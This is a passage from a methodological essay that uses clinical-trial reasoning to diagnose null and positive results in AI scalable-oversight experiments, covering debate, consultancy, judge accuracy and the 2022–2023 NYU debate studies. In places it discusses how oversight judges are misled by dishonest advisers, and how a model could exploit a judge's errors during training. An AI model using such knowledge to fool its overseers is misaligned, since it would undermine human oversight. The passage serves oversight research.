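| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Carro and colleagues think the relevant facts were probably in the models' training data, which left the models little room to improve. This explanation fits two of the six judges well. Debate reduced errors by a net 28% for the 92 people, 37% for GPT-5.2 and 43% for Gemini 3 Flash, although the reduction for Gemini 3 Flash was not statistically significant. By this measure, debate may have helped these two models at least as much as it helped people.

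A lack of room to improve cannot explain why other judges got worse. Gemma-3-4B, the weakest judge in the table, could have gained almost 28 points but lost 25. It may have been unable to evaluate the arguments, like a patient with a severe deficit who cannot respond to treatment.

The team also artificially created room for improvement by instructing models to hold a true or a false belief about each technology, which lowered their initial accuracy to about 50%. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of two of the five larger models, GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%).

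A model that has been told to believe something false is a poor substitute for a judge that does not know the answer. The instructions asked the model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the debate gave it strong reasons, so a model that kept its false belief may have been following them. Hiding information from the judge avoids this conflict. Khan and colleagues did this with science-fiction stories, and debate helped their AI judges.

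### Questions on which two models disagree

Researchers can also enrich an experiment by keeping only the questions on which two expert models disagree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, published in July 2026, had two models independently answer questions from three difficult benchmarks and kept 620 questions on which exactly one model was right. Weaker models then served as judges.

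| Help the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both experts | 57.0% |
| Experts working through their disagreement | 62.1% |

Judges had plenty of room to improve, and every kind of help raised their accuracy, but much of the rise came from the selection rule. On each question, exactly one of the two experts was right, so a judge who chose between their answers by tossing a coin would have scored 50%. Judges using debate did no better than 50% on average, and scored as low as 33% in one condition on the hardest benchmark.

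Even the best result, 62.1%, was slightly below the 64.6% a judge would have scored by always trusting the stronger expert in each pair. After working through their disagreements, the experts agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and one of the judges adopted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% therefore mainly measures how often the experts agreed on the right answer.

The researchers needed the answer key to apply their rule, and an overseer has no answer key for an unsolved problem. The overseer can see that two models disagree but not whether either is right. Doctors prescribing mepolizumab do not have this problem, because they can count a patient's eosinophils before treatment. A selection rule for oversight would be more useful if it relied only on things an overseer can observe, such as disagreement between models or a judge's uncertainty.

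### Subgroups found after a null result

Enrichment becomes misleading when researchers choose the group after seeing the results. Suppose debate has no effect, and a team divides its judges and questions into ten groups to see whether it worked in any of them. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, the chance of finding at least one apparent effect is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or 40%.

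The team could then report, for example, that debate helps confident judges on legal questions, and could probably think of a reason why.

Cancer researchers often face this temptation. In *Beyond the P Value*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a method for diagnosing cancer trials that missed their main goal, and list unsuitable patients among the causes. One of their examples is a phase II trial of two immunotherapy drugs for cancers of unknown origin. Tumours responded in only 16% of patients overall, but in 60% of those whose tumours had many mutations and 7.7% of the others. These figures imply that only about one patient in six had a tumour with many mutations, so the 60% may come from very few people. Li and colleagues find the result promising but advise extreme caution with evidence that comes only from subgroups.

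The same caution applies to debate experiments. Carro and colleagues divided human judges by their confidence before the debate, using three cut-offs. The less confident judges gained about 4 points more at each cut-off, but none of the differences was significant. The three comparisons also used the same people, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Elasky and colleagues have stronger evidence, though with a similar weakness, that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at classifying answers, as it was in three of their five pairings. They propose that anyone planning to rely on debate first check whether the critic has this advantage and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

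There are ten ways to choose three pairings out of five, so a trait unrelated to debate's success would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings highest. The team considered at least three traits. For three irrelevant traits that are independent of one another, the chance that at least one would fit perfectly is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The transcripts also support the rule, since judges in the successful pairings checked the critic's claims. The researchers call the rule a hypothesis, and it needs testing on new pairings.

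Selecting a group for its poor results can also mislead researchers. Patients who have just had an unusually bad year tend to have a better one next, with or without treatment. In the trial by Ortega and colleagues, patients in the placebo group averaged 3.6 severe attacks in the year before the trial but only 1.75 a year during it. Better care during the trial may explain part of the fall. Without a placebo group, mepolizumab would have seemed to prevent about three-quarters of attacks, when it actually prevented about half.

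The effect on judges could be even larger. A judge that guesses the answers to 200 two-choice questions will get about 100 wrong. If a researcher keeps only those 100 and asks them again after a debate, the judge will get about 50 right by guessing again, even if it ignores the debate. To avoid crediting the debate with this gain, researchers need to measure the judge's unaided accuracy again on the selected questions, or compare judges that saw a debate with judges that did not.

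Selecting questions that a model got wrong creates another bias, because anything that makes people trust the model less will help on those questions, even though it would do harm on questions the model got right. The gain that Recchia and colleagues found on such questions may therefore reflect greater distrust, and does not show that reading both arguments helped people tell when the model was wrong.

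### Fixing the selection rule and testing it on new cases

Drug researchers guard against false subgroups by testing a promising pattern in a new trial that admits only patients who fit it. The mepolizumab researchers did this more than once. The drug's weak effect on asthma attacks in 2007 led to trials in patients with high eosinophil counts. According to *Severe Eosinophilic Asthma*, the 2012 trial then showed that the two main predictors of benefit were blood eosinophil count and the number of attacks in the previous year.

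Ortega and colleagues required both for entry. Patients needed two or more recent attacks, and either at least 150 eosinophils per microlitre at screening or at least 300 at some time in the previous year. The drug again prevented about half of attacks, in 576 patients whose results had not been used to choose the rule. Denali is similarly testing BIIB122 only in people with a LRRK2 variant.

An oversight team could follow the same steps. After a null result, it might notice that debate seemed to help on questions that judges got right less than 60% of the time on their own, if they could follow the decisive point. The team would write down the rule, including the cut-off and the number of unaided attempts used to measure accuracy. It would then apply the rule to new questions and new judges, and randomly assign half of the judges to see a debate. If the benefit disappeared, the original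 pattern was probably due to chance.

Writing new questions usually costs less than recruiting new patients, so oversight researchers have less excuse for skipping this step. But they have to make sure the questions are really new. An AI judge may have seen a public benchmark in training, and reworded versions of the original questions would repeat whatever peculiarities produced the pattern.

A successful enriched experiment still applies only to the kind of cases it selected. The effect on all cases is

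overall gain = p × (gain in selected cases) + (1 − p) × (gain in the others),

where p is the share of cases that meet the rule. In the July 2026 experiment, working through disagreements beat debate by 12.9 points. If 15% of an overseer's questions met the selection rule (an invented figure) and the method made no difference to the rest, the overall advantage would be 0.15 × 12.9 ≈ 1.9 points. The method could also do harm on the questions that the researchers left out, which would make the advantage smaller or reverse it.

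Researchers can estimate the missing part of the formula by also testing a random sample of the excluded cases. In experiments that keep only questions on which the two models disagree, the most important excluded cases are those where both models give the same wrong answer, because an overseer who looks only at disagreements would never examine them.

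## Checking that the trial could have detected a benefit

Patients in depression trials often improve on placebo, some much more than others. This makes a drug's extra benefit hard to detect, even if researchers chose suitable patients and gave them enough of the drug. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the FDA's edition of an international guideline, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. It lists depression, anxiety, dementia and seasonal allergies among the conditions in which effective drugs do not regularly beat placebo.

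A null result alone does not show whether a trial had assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a benefit if the drug has one. The result counts against the drug only if the trial had that ability, in which case the trial is called negative. Otherwise the trial is called failed, and the drug may still work.

### Antidepressant trials with three groups

Researchers can tell failed trials from negative ones by including a drug that there is already good evidence for. They randomly assign patients to the new drug, the established drug or a placebo. As Ng explains in *Three treatment groups*, this design measures the new drug's effect, and comparing the established drug with placebo shows whether the trial could detect an effect.

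| Established drug against placebo | New drug against placebo | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | The new drug works |
| Better | No better | Negative trial |
| No better | No better | Failed trial |
| No better | Better | The new drug works, and its success shows that the trial was sensitive enough |

Approved antidepressants often fail to beat placebo in trials. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* cites an analysis of 38 trials from FDA files that supported the first approval of six popular drugs. Only 43% favoured the drug. *A Systematic Review of Comparative Efficacy of Treatments and Controls for Depression* also puts the failure rate at about half. Khin, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Exploratory Analyses of Efficacy Data From Major Depressive Disorder Trials*, studied trials submitted to the FDA over 25 years and found a high failure rate throughout,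 but could not identify the reasons.

Researchers disagree about what these failures mean. In *Is It Always Unethical to Use a Placebo in a Clinical Trial?*, Turner and Tramèr attribute the failures to trials that lack assay sensitivity. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* takes them as evidence against the drugs, noting that the drugs beat placebo by an average of less than 2 points on the standard depression scale.

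A small but real benefit could produce about as many failures. Khin and colleagues had data on 21,611 patients in 81 trials, an average of 267 per trial, or 89 per group in a trial with three groups. Suppose a drug improves scores by 2.5 points more than placebo, which is between the averages they found for fixed-dose trials (2.0) and flexible-dose trials (2.9). If patients' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points (an assumed figure), the drug would beat placebo by a statistically significant margin in only about 55% of such trials.

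On the same assumptions, a single negative trial is only moderate evidence against a new drug. A new drug exactly as effective as the established one would fail to show a benefit in about 30% of the trials in which the established drug showed one. Researchers should therefore also compare the two drugs directly.

According to The People's Pharmacy, FDA reviewers found that the antidepressant gepirone did significantly worse than an established antidepressant in three trials. A trial that finds a difference between two treatments must have had some assay sensitivity, so a lack of sensitivity is a poor explanation for gepirone's results in those trials. The FDA rejected the drug four times before approving it in 2023.

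Companies have a reason to describe their null results as failed trials. According to slides by Khin, the FDA ordinarily requires two positive trials but also considers the negative and failed ones. A company with two successes and several null results therefore benefits if reviewers blame the trials rather than the drug. FDA's *December 1, 2015 Meeting of the PDAC* (2015), a memo to its outside advisers, shows that gepirone's maker was appealing the agency's view that the evidence was insufficient. The advisers voted 9 to 4 that the drug's effectiveness had not been demonstrated. Researchers who have spent years on an oversight protocol may be similarly tempted to blame the experiment for a null result.

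### Asundexian and the choice of comparator

A drug can fail against one comparator and succeed against another. Bayer's anti-clotting drug asundexian did worse than the standard drug apixaban at preventing strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots to form in the heart. Bayer stopped that trial, OCEANIC-AF, ahead of schedule in November 2023. In a later trial, OCEANIC-STROKE, people who had recently had a stroke or a brief warning stroke took asundexian or a placebo along with their usual antiplatelet drugs, and those on asundexian had fewer further strokes.

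OCEANIC-AF detected a difference between the two drugs, so it was not a failed trial. But without a placebo group, it could not show whether asundexian was better than no treatment. Asundexian's success in a later trial does not settle this either, because the two trials enrolled different patients, whose clots formed in different ways.

The FDA guideline adds that a comparison may be unfair if one drug's dose is too low or if the patients have already failed to respond to the other drug. OCEANIC-AF showed that asundexian, at the dose tested, was a poor replacement for apixaban. A company that concluded from this result that asundexian did not prevent strokes would have abandoned a useful treatment.

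### Unaided judges, fully informed judges and consultancy

Oversight researchers could copy the three-group design, although its application to oversight is an inference. Judges without help would correspond to the placebo group, and judges with full information, such as the hidden passage or a worked solution, to the patients on the established drug. The figures below are invented.

| Unaided judges | Judges with debate | Judges with full information | Interpretation |
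|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 90% | Negative, if there were enough judgements |
| 60% | 61% | 62% | Failed: even full information barely helped |
| 88% | 89% | 90% | Failed: the judges had little room to improve |

Full information is a stronger treatment than debate, so an experiment could detect a 30-point gain from it and still miss a 4-point gain from debate. Researchers could add a weaker control by revealing the right answer to some judges on a random tenth of the questions. If those judges would otherwise score 60%, they should score 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 100% = 64%. If the experiment can't detect that rise, it probably can't detect an equally large gain from debate. This control checks only the sample size and the recording of answers, so researchers would still need the fully informed judges to show that judges can use good evidence.

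Many experiments compare debate only with consultancy. If judges are equally accurate with both, both methods may have helped them, or neither may have. Drug trials that compare only two active treatments have the same problem, and adding an unaided group solves it.

The kind of consultancy matters too. Recchia and colleagues report that Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*, criticise using consultancy with assigned answers as a benchmark. They propose measuring how strongly a protocol rewards an adviser for telling the truth over deceiving the judge.

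This measure and accuracy can rank protocols differently. Suppose a judge believes everything an adviser says. In open consultancy, an adviser that chooses the right answer 75% of the time gives the judge 75% accuracy. But the adviser would persuade the judge just as often by lying, so the protocol gives it no reason to be honest. If the honest side wins 70% of debates, the judge is less accurate, at 70%, but an honest debater wins 40 percentage points more often than a dishonest one. Debate therefore looks worse than open consultancy for getting answers from this adviser but better for training it.

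Recchia and colleagues recommend considering open consultancy as a baseline because a protocol should do better than simply trusting the model. This is a sensible test for anyone who wants correct answers from a model that is usually right, but it is less useful for judging whether a protocol would catch such a model if it lies when it matters. Fabien Roger's original proposal for open consultancy would also train the adviser to be convincing, which would make the baseline even harder to beat.

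The same comparator can vary in strength depending on the judge's prompt. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge in one of their pairings a simpler prompt, debate's lead over open consultancy fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points because consultancy's score rose while debate's hardly changed. Some of the original lead came from a prompt that made consultancy perform poorly.

### Sample size and repeated judgements

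Small gains require far more judgements than large ones. With the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gain that is really there, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracy without and with the protocol.

| Rise in accuracy | Judgements per group |
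|---|---|
| 60% to 62% | about 9,300 |
| 60% to 65% | about 1,470 |
| 60% to 70% | about 350 |
| 60% to 80% | about 80 |

Several answers from one person count for less than the same number of answers from different people, because a careful or well-informed person tends to do well on all of them. When each person sees only one protocol, researchers can correct for this by dividing the number of judgements by

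1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Thirty people who answer 50 questions each provide 1,500 judgements. If ρ is 0.05, these are worth only 1,500 / 3.45 ≈ 435 independent ones.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments that randomly give some people access to AI, recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims. At that threshold, detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take about 2,490 judgements per group.

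It also suggests planning for a standardised effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when earlier research doesn't indicate what size to expect. If each judge answers one question, a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65% is an effect of only about 0.1. An experiment just large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 at the usual 5% threshold would detect this rise about one time in six. Oversight researchers should therefore base their sample size on the smallest gain they care about. Nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves experiments.

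A null result from a small sample doesn't show that two treatments are equally good, though researchers often treat it that way. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* cites a review of 88 papers published between 1992 and 1996 that claimed two treatments were equivalent. In 67% of them, the claim followed a failed attempt to show that one was better. Only 23% had set a limit on how much the treatments could differ and used a suitable test to confirm that the difference fell within it.

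Oversight researchers can set such a limit too. If a 3-point gain would be worth having, they can rule it out only when the whole confidence interval for the gain is below 3 points. An interval from −3 to +1 rules it out, but one from −2 to +10 does not.

### Two null results against open consultancy

These are roughly the intervals from the two experiments by Recchia and colleagues. One tested whether people judged better after reading arguments for both answers, and the other tested whether a list of research questions helped. In both experiments, the model answered 75% of the questions correctly. The intervals in the table are approximate and were calculated from the published results.

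| | Both arguments | Research list |
|---|---|---|
| People | 192 | 106 |
| Questions per person | 4 | 48 |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Planned power | 85% to show that people with the model beat the model alone | 90% to detect a gain of about 8 points from the list |
| Accuracy with open consultancy alone | 69% | 74% |
| Accuracy with the added help | 73% | 73% |
| 95% interval for the gain, in points | −2 to +10 | −3 to +1 |

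Both models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. The results are now most useful as examples of how to diagnose a null result.

The experiment with both arguments was too small to settle whether reading them helped. Each group made 384 judgements, and reliably detecting a rise from 69% to 73% would take about 2,000. Consulting the model did raise people's accuracy, from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

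In this experiment, people who had not read the arguments did significantly worse than the model alone (p = 0.003), while people who had read them did not (p = 0.37). This pair of results does not show that the arguments helped, because when Recchia and colleagues compared how much each group improved, the difference was not significant (p = 0.43).

The arguments did seem to help on the quarter of questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001), and the team found no matching loss on the rest. If the whole 4-point difference came from that quarter, the gain there would be about 16 points. The team had not planned this analysis in advance.

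The research-list experiment was much more precise, and could probably have detected a gain of about 3 points. But even a precise experiment can lack assay sensitivity, meaning that it is unable to show a benefit, for example because nobody had time to use the help.

Results from a small additional group give some reason to suspect this. Ten people answered the questions using only web searches and also got 73% right. Neither the model's answers nor the research list clearly improved on web searches alone. In an antidepressant trial, the same pattern would suggest that the trial had failed.

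The parallel is weak because the team did not assign these ten people at random, and their average could easily have been anywhere from 64% to 82%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, so the questions left room for improvement. The experiment shows that these lists did not help these participants much, but it does not show that a benefit from better help would have been detected.

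People's scores may not have risen because of how they used their research time. After about 20 minutes of searching, they were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Some wrote that they had found nothing that contradicted the model and took this as a sign that it was right, which Recchia and colleagues call confirmation bias. A list of good questions may not help much if people use it to look for evidence that the model is right.

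Payment may also have mattered. Among the first 67 people, those with the list did slightly worse than those without it (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). The difference disappeared among the other 39, who were offered $15 for each correct answer. But the team also changed the instructions for this group, and the group was small, so the comparison does not show that payment removed the difference.

More participants would not have made the result apply to more kinds of question. Differences between questions accounted for about nine times as much variation as differences between people, and the model was wrong on only 12 of the 48 questions. A protocol meant to catch errors needs to be tested on many different errors. The same applies to AI judges, because running one a thousand times on the same 12 errors does not show how it would handle others.

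In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test with human judges and a frontier model in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy. Elasky and colleagues have since found protocols that beat it, but with AI judges. Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusion to the simple protocols they tested, and write that the null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly".

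### Diagnosing a positive result

A missing comparator can also make a positive result misleading. In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people may have beaten the model partly by simply answering what they knew and trusting the model on the rest. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual questions and found that people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, while those who answered wrongly had sent 5.6. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

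The pattern did not appear for questions about long stories, which people had too little time to read in full. This fits the explanation, because nobody could have known the answers beforehand.

A person can beat the model with this strategy without evaluating any of its arguments. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%. The model gets 65% right, both overall and on the questions the person does not know. Together they score

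0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.79, or 79%.

With a model that is right 98% of the time, they would score 98.8%, less than one point above the model alone.

Researchers could include this strategy as a comparator. They would record each person's answer and confidence before showing them the model's response, then calculate the score they would get by keeping the confident answers and replacing the rest with the model's. A protocol that beats this score has done more than combine people's initial answers with the model's. The comparison needs no extra participants if the experiment already collects initial answers and confidence.

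### Whether accuracy is the right outcome

Researchers can also miss a benefit by measuring the wrong outcome. In a trial comparing a fast-acting painkiller with a longer-lasting one for dental pain, for example, giving more weight to pain relief in the first hours favours the fast-acting drug, and giving more weight to relief in later hours favours the other.

In the experiment with both arguments, people who read the arguments were slightly more accurate than those who didn't, though not significantly so. But they did worse on the Brier score, which penalises people for putting too much confidence in wrong answers or too little in right ones (0.376 against 0.329, where lower is better; p = 0.006). Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who didn't read the arguments had better Brier scores because they trusted the model more, and it was usually right.

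Accuracy is an especially poor measure if developers will use the judge's verdicts to train a model, because it counts wrong approvals and wrong rejections equally. Approving a wrong answer rewards the mistake, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. Elasky and colleagues consider wrong approvals more serious because they teach the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

Suppose a model produces 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and two judges decide which ones to reward.

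| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong answers approved | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Share of rewards that go to wrong answers | 20% | 6% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

An experiment that measured only accuracy would find no difference between these judges, although judge A approves everything and provides no useful training signal. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 to avoid this problem. They first calculated an F1 score for each verdict:

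F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

For the verdict "wrong", a hit is a wrong answer the judge rejects, a false alarm is a right answer it rejects, and a miss is a wrong answer it approves. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong". Judge A never rejects anything, so its score for "wrong" is zero.

In the three pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that judges approved wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as they did without debate. The F1 score rose by 21 to 25 points for wrong answers and by 4 to 7 points for right answers. If most of a model's answers were right, accuracy would understate this kind of improvement.

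Macro-F1 is limited too, because it gives no extra weight to wrong approvals, which may do more damage in training than wrong rejections. Counting only wrong approvals would be worse, since a judge that rejected everything would get a perfect score. A better measure would weight each error according to how the verdicts will be used.

Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts but did not train a model on them, so their scores are like a biomarker in a drug trial. Better verdicts should lead to better training, but a model might still learn to exploit the judge's remaining mistakes. Kenton and colleagues came closer to measuring the outcome that matters by tracking their model's accuracy during training.

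Researchers should choose the main outcome before they see the results. A team that finds no gain in accuracy could try macro-F1, the Brier score and wrong approvals until one shows an improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises against searching for new measures after a null result, and asks researchers who change their main outcome to report the original one too. A gain found this way could still be real, but the team would need to test it on new questions.

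## Diagnosing the 2022 debate null results step by step

In 2022, researchers at New York University tested twice whether debate helps people answer hard questions about short stories and found no benefit either time. In 2023, an overlapping team used questions from the same collection, and judges answered correctly 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. People wrote the arguments in every comparison, so weak AI debaters cannot explain the difference in results. The measurements below come from the researchers' papers, but sorting them into the checks from drug trials is an inference.

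### The task and the results

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for one answer or the other in at most 500 characters, with one to three quotations as evidence. The writers did not respond to each other's arguments.

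The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They had 90 seconds with the whole story and another 30 to choose an answer. At different times they saw the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, or the story with the quotations and the arguments.

A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments from a new group of freelancers. The team hired 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and gave them five minutes per judgement. Judges could decline to answer, and the bonuses made declining worthwhile if they were less than 60% sure, a threshold later raised to 75%.

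| Experiment | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments | Effect of the arguments, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 73% | 71% | −3 (−6 to +1) |
| Two-turn, weak incentive to abstain | 81% | 78% | −3 (−7 to 0) |
| Two-turn, strong incentive to abstain | 83% | 83% | 0 (−3 to +3) |

The effects were calculated before rounding, and the two-turn figures leave out questions that judges declined to answer. Parrish and colleagues published no intervals, so the intervals here are estimates. For the single-turn study, they reported accuracy for three groups of questions, one of which contained about half the total. The averages here assume that the other two groups were the same size. The single-turn interval counts the three judges of each question as one observation. The two-turn paper does not give the number of judgements, so the intervals calculated for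 it assume 1,000 answers per group.

### Whether judges received and used the decisive points

Nobody checked whether the honest side's arguments contained the decisive point. The closest measurement comes from the two-turn study, where team members read four of the stories and rated each argument's quality out of 10, based on whether they could think of a better one. Opening arguments averaged 7.5 for right answers and 7.2 for wrong ones, and counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1 respectively. Many of the honest arguments therefore probably made the decisive point when the story contained one.

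The single-turn judges may not have read the arguments closely. They took a median of 54 seconds when given only the quotations and 57 seconds when given the quotations and arguments. Two full-length arguments come to about 170 words, which take roughly 45 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. With only three more seconds, judges must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the story.

In a survey of 91 workers, 51 said they used the arguments and 21 said they disregarded them, often because they had been misled before. The two groups were about equally accurate, but workers who said they read the quotations did significantly better than those who did not.

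The arguments still influenced some verdicts. For every ten extra words in an argument, judges were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, although arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so length did not indicate which answer was right.

Poor engagement is a weaker explanation for the two-turn result. In the pilot, the judges the team later kept spent a median of 73 seconds on the opening material before they could see the story, so they probably read it. In a survey after the pilot, 28 of the 32 judges described their strategies. Most said they had looked for the argument that made the most sense, and many said they had relied on the quotations. The paper reports no test of whether the judges understood the decisive points.

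### Whether there was enough argument, and whether it was good enough

Parrish and colleagues tried time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds with an earlier group of single-turn judges. Accuracy hardly changed, and they concluded that lack of time probably wasn't what limited judges who had the arguments. But a longer limit increases the dose only if judges use the extra time, and most judges in the main experiment answered before their 90 seconds ran out.

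The pay gave workers a reason to hurry. They earned $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for a right answer, which comes to about $27 an hour at 57 seconds per question and 71% accuracy. A worker who took twice as long and reached 90% accuracy would have earned about $16 an hour.

In the two-turn study, judges had more time and read more arguments, but their accuracy stayed flat. With the weak incentive to abstain, judges who saw arguments were right on 78% of the questions they answered, both before and after reading the counter-arguments. The raters thought that 90% of the counter-arguments for right answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the other side.

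Two turns may still be too few. Neither side had to defend its counter-argument, and judges could not ask about anything they found unclear. The writers' pay may also have favoured the dishonest side. In the single-turn study, a writer earned $0.10 for each judge persuaded of a right answer and $0.50 for each persuaded of a wrong one. In the two-turn study, the bonuses were $0.20 and $0.75. The team paid more for wrong answers because they are harder to defend, but this also gave writers more reason to polish a misleading argument. However, the quality ratings show no sign that the misleading arguments were better.

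### Whether the judges and questions left room to improve

Judges had room to improve. *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022), a post about the single-turn study, notes that people who read the stories without a time limit get about 90% of the questions right. Judges with quotations got 73%.

Debate might not have been able to close that gap. Parrish and colleagues found that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, had a reasonable case for either answer. They suspected that these questions made the task especially hard for debate, but did not report how many there were. Beth Barnes, who had run earlier debate experiments on long texts, described a related problem in a comment on Bowman's post. People often can't say which words led them to see a hidden meaning in a text, so an honest debater may know the right answer but be unable to argue for it.

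The judges may also have been too well informed to need much help from the debaters, because they could search the story for relevant passages themselves. They got about 67% of the questions right that way, without any quotations or arguments.

### Whether the design could have shown a benefit

In the single-turn study, quotations played roughly the same role as the established drug in a three-group antidepressant trial. Adding them to the story raised accuracy by about 6 points (interval 3 to 9), so the experiment could detect help of that size. The interval for the arguments extends to a gain of only about 1 point. By the standards of a drug trial, the study was therefore a negative trial of adding short written arguments to quotations under those conditions.

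The two-turn study had no group without quotations, so it lacked this check. It could have missed a gain of a few points, particularly with the strong incentive to abstain. With the weak incentive, judges who read arguments were more often confidently wrong. This may be a sign of harm, but the overall effect was not significant.

The comparison group, which saw quotations but no arguments, also received part of the treatment. Its quotations came from the people arguing for each answer, so judges already had evidence from both sides. Compared with the story alone, quotations and arguments together raised single-turn accuracy by about 3 points, with an interval from 0 to 7. If the researchers had omitted the quotations-only group, they might have reported a small success for debate.

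### What changed in 2023

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) kept the stories but hid them from the judges, who saw only what the debaters quoted. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, 12 of them from the university's debate team. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, could ask questions, and decided whether to continue, which slightly lowered their score. In consultancy, the adviser was assigned an answer and had twice the space per round.

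Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from these figures, runs from about 0 to 21 percentage points.

| | Single-turn, 2022 | Two-turn, 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | One argument per side | One argument and one counter-argument per side | As many as the judge wanted, 2.7 rounds on average |
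| Access to the story | All of it | All of it | Quoted excerpts, 3.5% of the story on average |
| Expertise gap | Judges could look for the answer | Judges could look for the answer | Judges depended on the debaters |
| Time | 90 seconds | 5 minutes per judgement | No limit |
| Questions to debaters | No | No | Yes |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly experienced debaters |
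| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | The debaters themselves, with regular feedback |
| Questions | Included some debatable ones | Included some debatable ones | Only those on which all careful readers had agreed |
| Comparison | Story and both sides' quotations | Story and both sides' quotations | Consultancy |

The expertise gap follows from access to the story, so it does not count as a separate change, and eight remain. If any combination of these eight could have produced the success, there are 2⁸ − 1 = 255 possible explanations. The experiment cannot show which is correct, because the team made all the changes together.

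After the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need arguments that respond to each other. Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate, strongly suspected that multi-turn debates could handle these questions. After two-turn debates also failed, Bowman wrote that the team was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task with limited time and discussion. Michael and colleagues credit the later success to debates without a fixed length, judges who could ask questions, and a larger expertise gap.

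Other experiments give some support to the expertise-gap explanation. Valentine, who worked on the story debates with Khan, reports that early attempts failed when the judge and debaters had the same information, though he also blames weak judges. According to Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, found no benefit from debate on questions without a hidden text.

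The number of turns looks less important. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges who could not see the story were equally accurate after one turn and after two, and Elasky and colleagues got most of debate's benefit from a single critique. But both experiments used AI judges, and neither tested a long exchange in which a person asks the questions.

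### Two different questions about debate

The 2022 and 2023 results may not conflict. The 2022 experiments tested whether arguments help a judge who already has quotations from both sides. The 2023 experiment tested whether two opposing debaters help more than one adviser, who supplies quotations for only one side. Both results would occur if debate helped mainly because each side presents its own evidence, and the arguments added little.

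The errors in 2023 fit this explanation. Judges were wrong in 25 consultancies, and in 13 of them they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. If having that evidence had corrected all 13 verdicts, accuracy with consultancy would have been

(71 + 13) / 96 = 87.5%,

slightly above the figure for debate. Some judges would probably have been wrong anyway, so this is an upper limit. Khan and colleagues' finding that an AI judge did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments points the same way.

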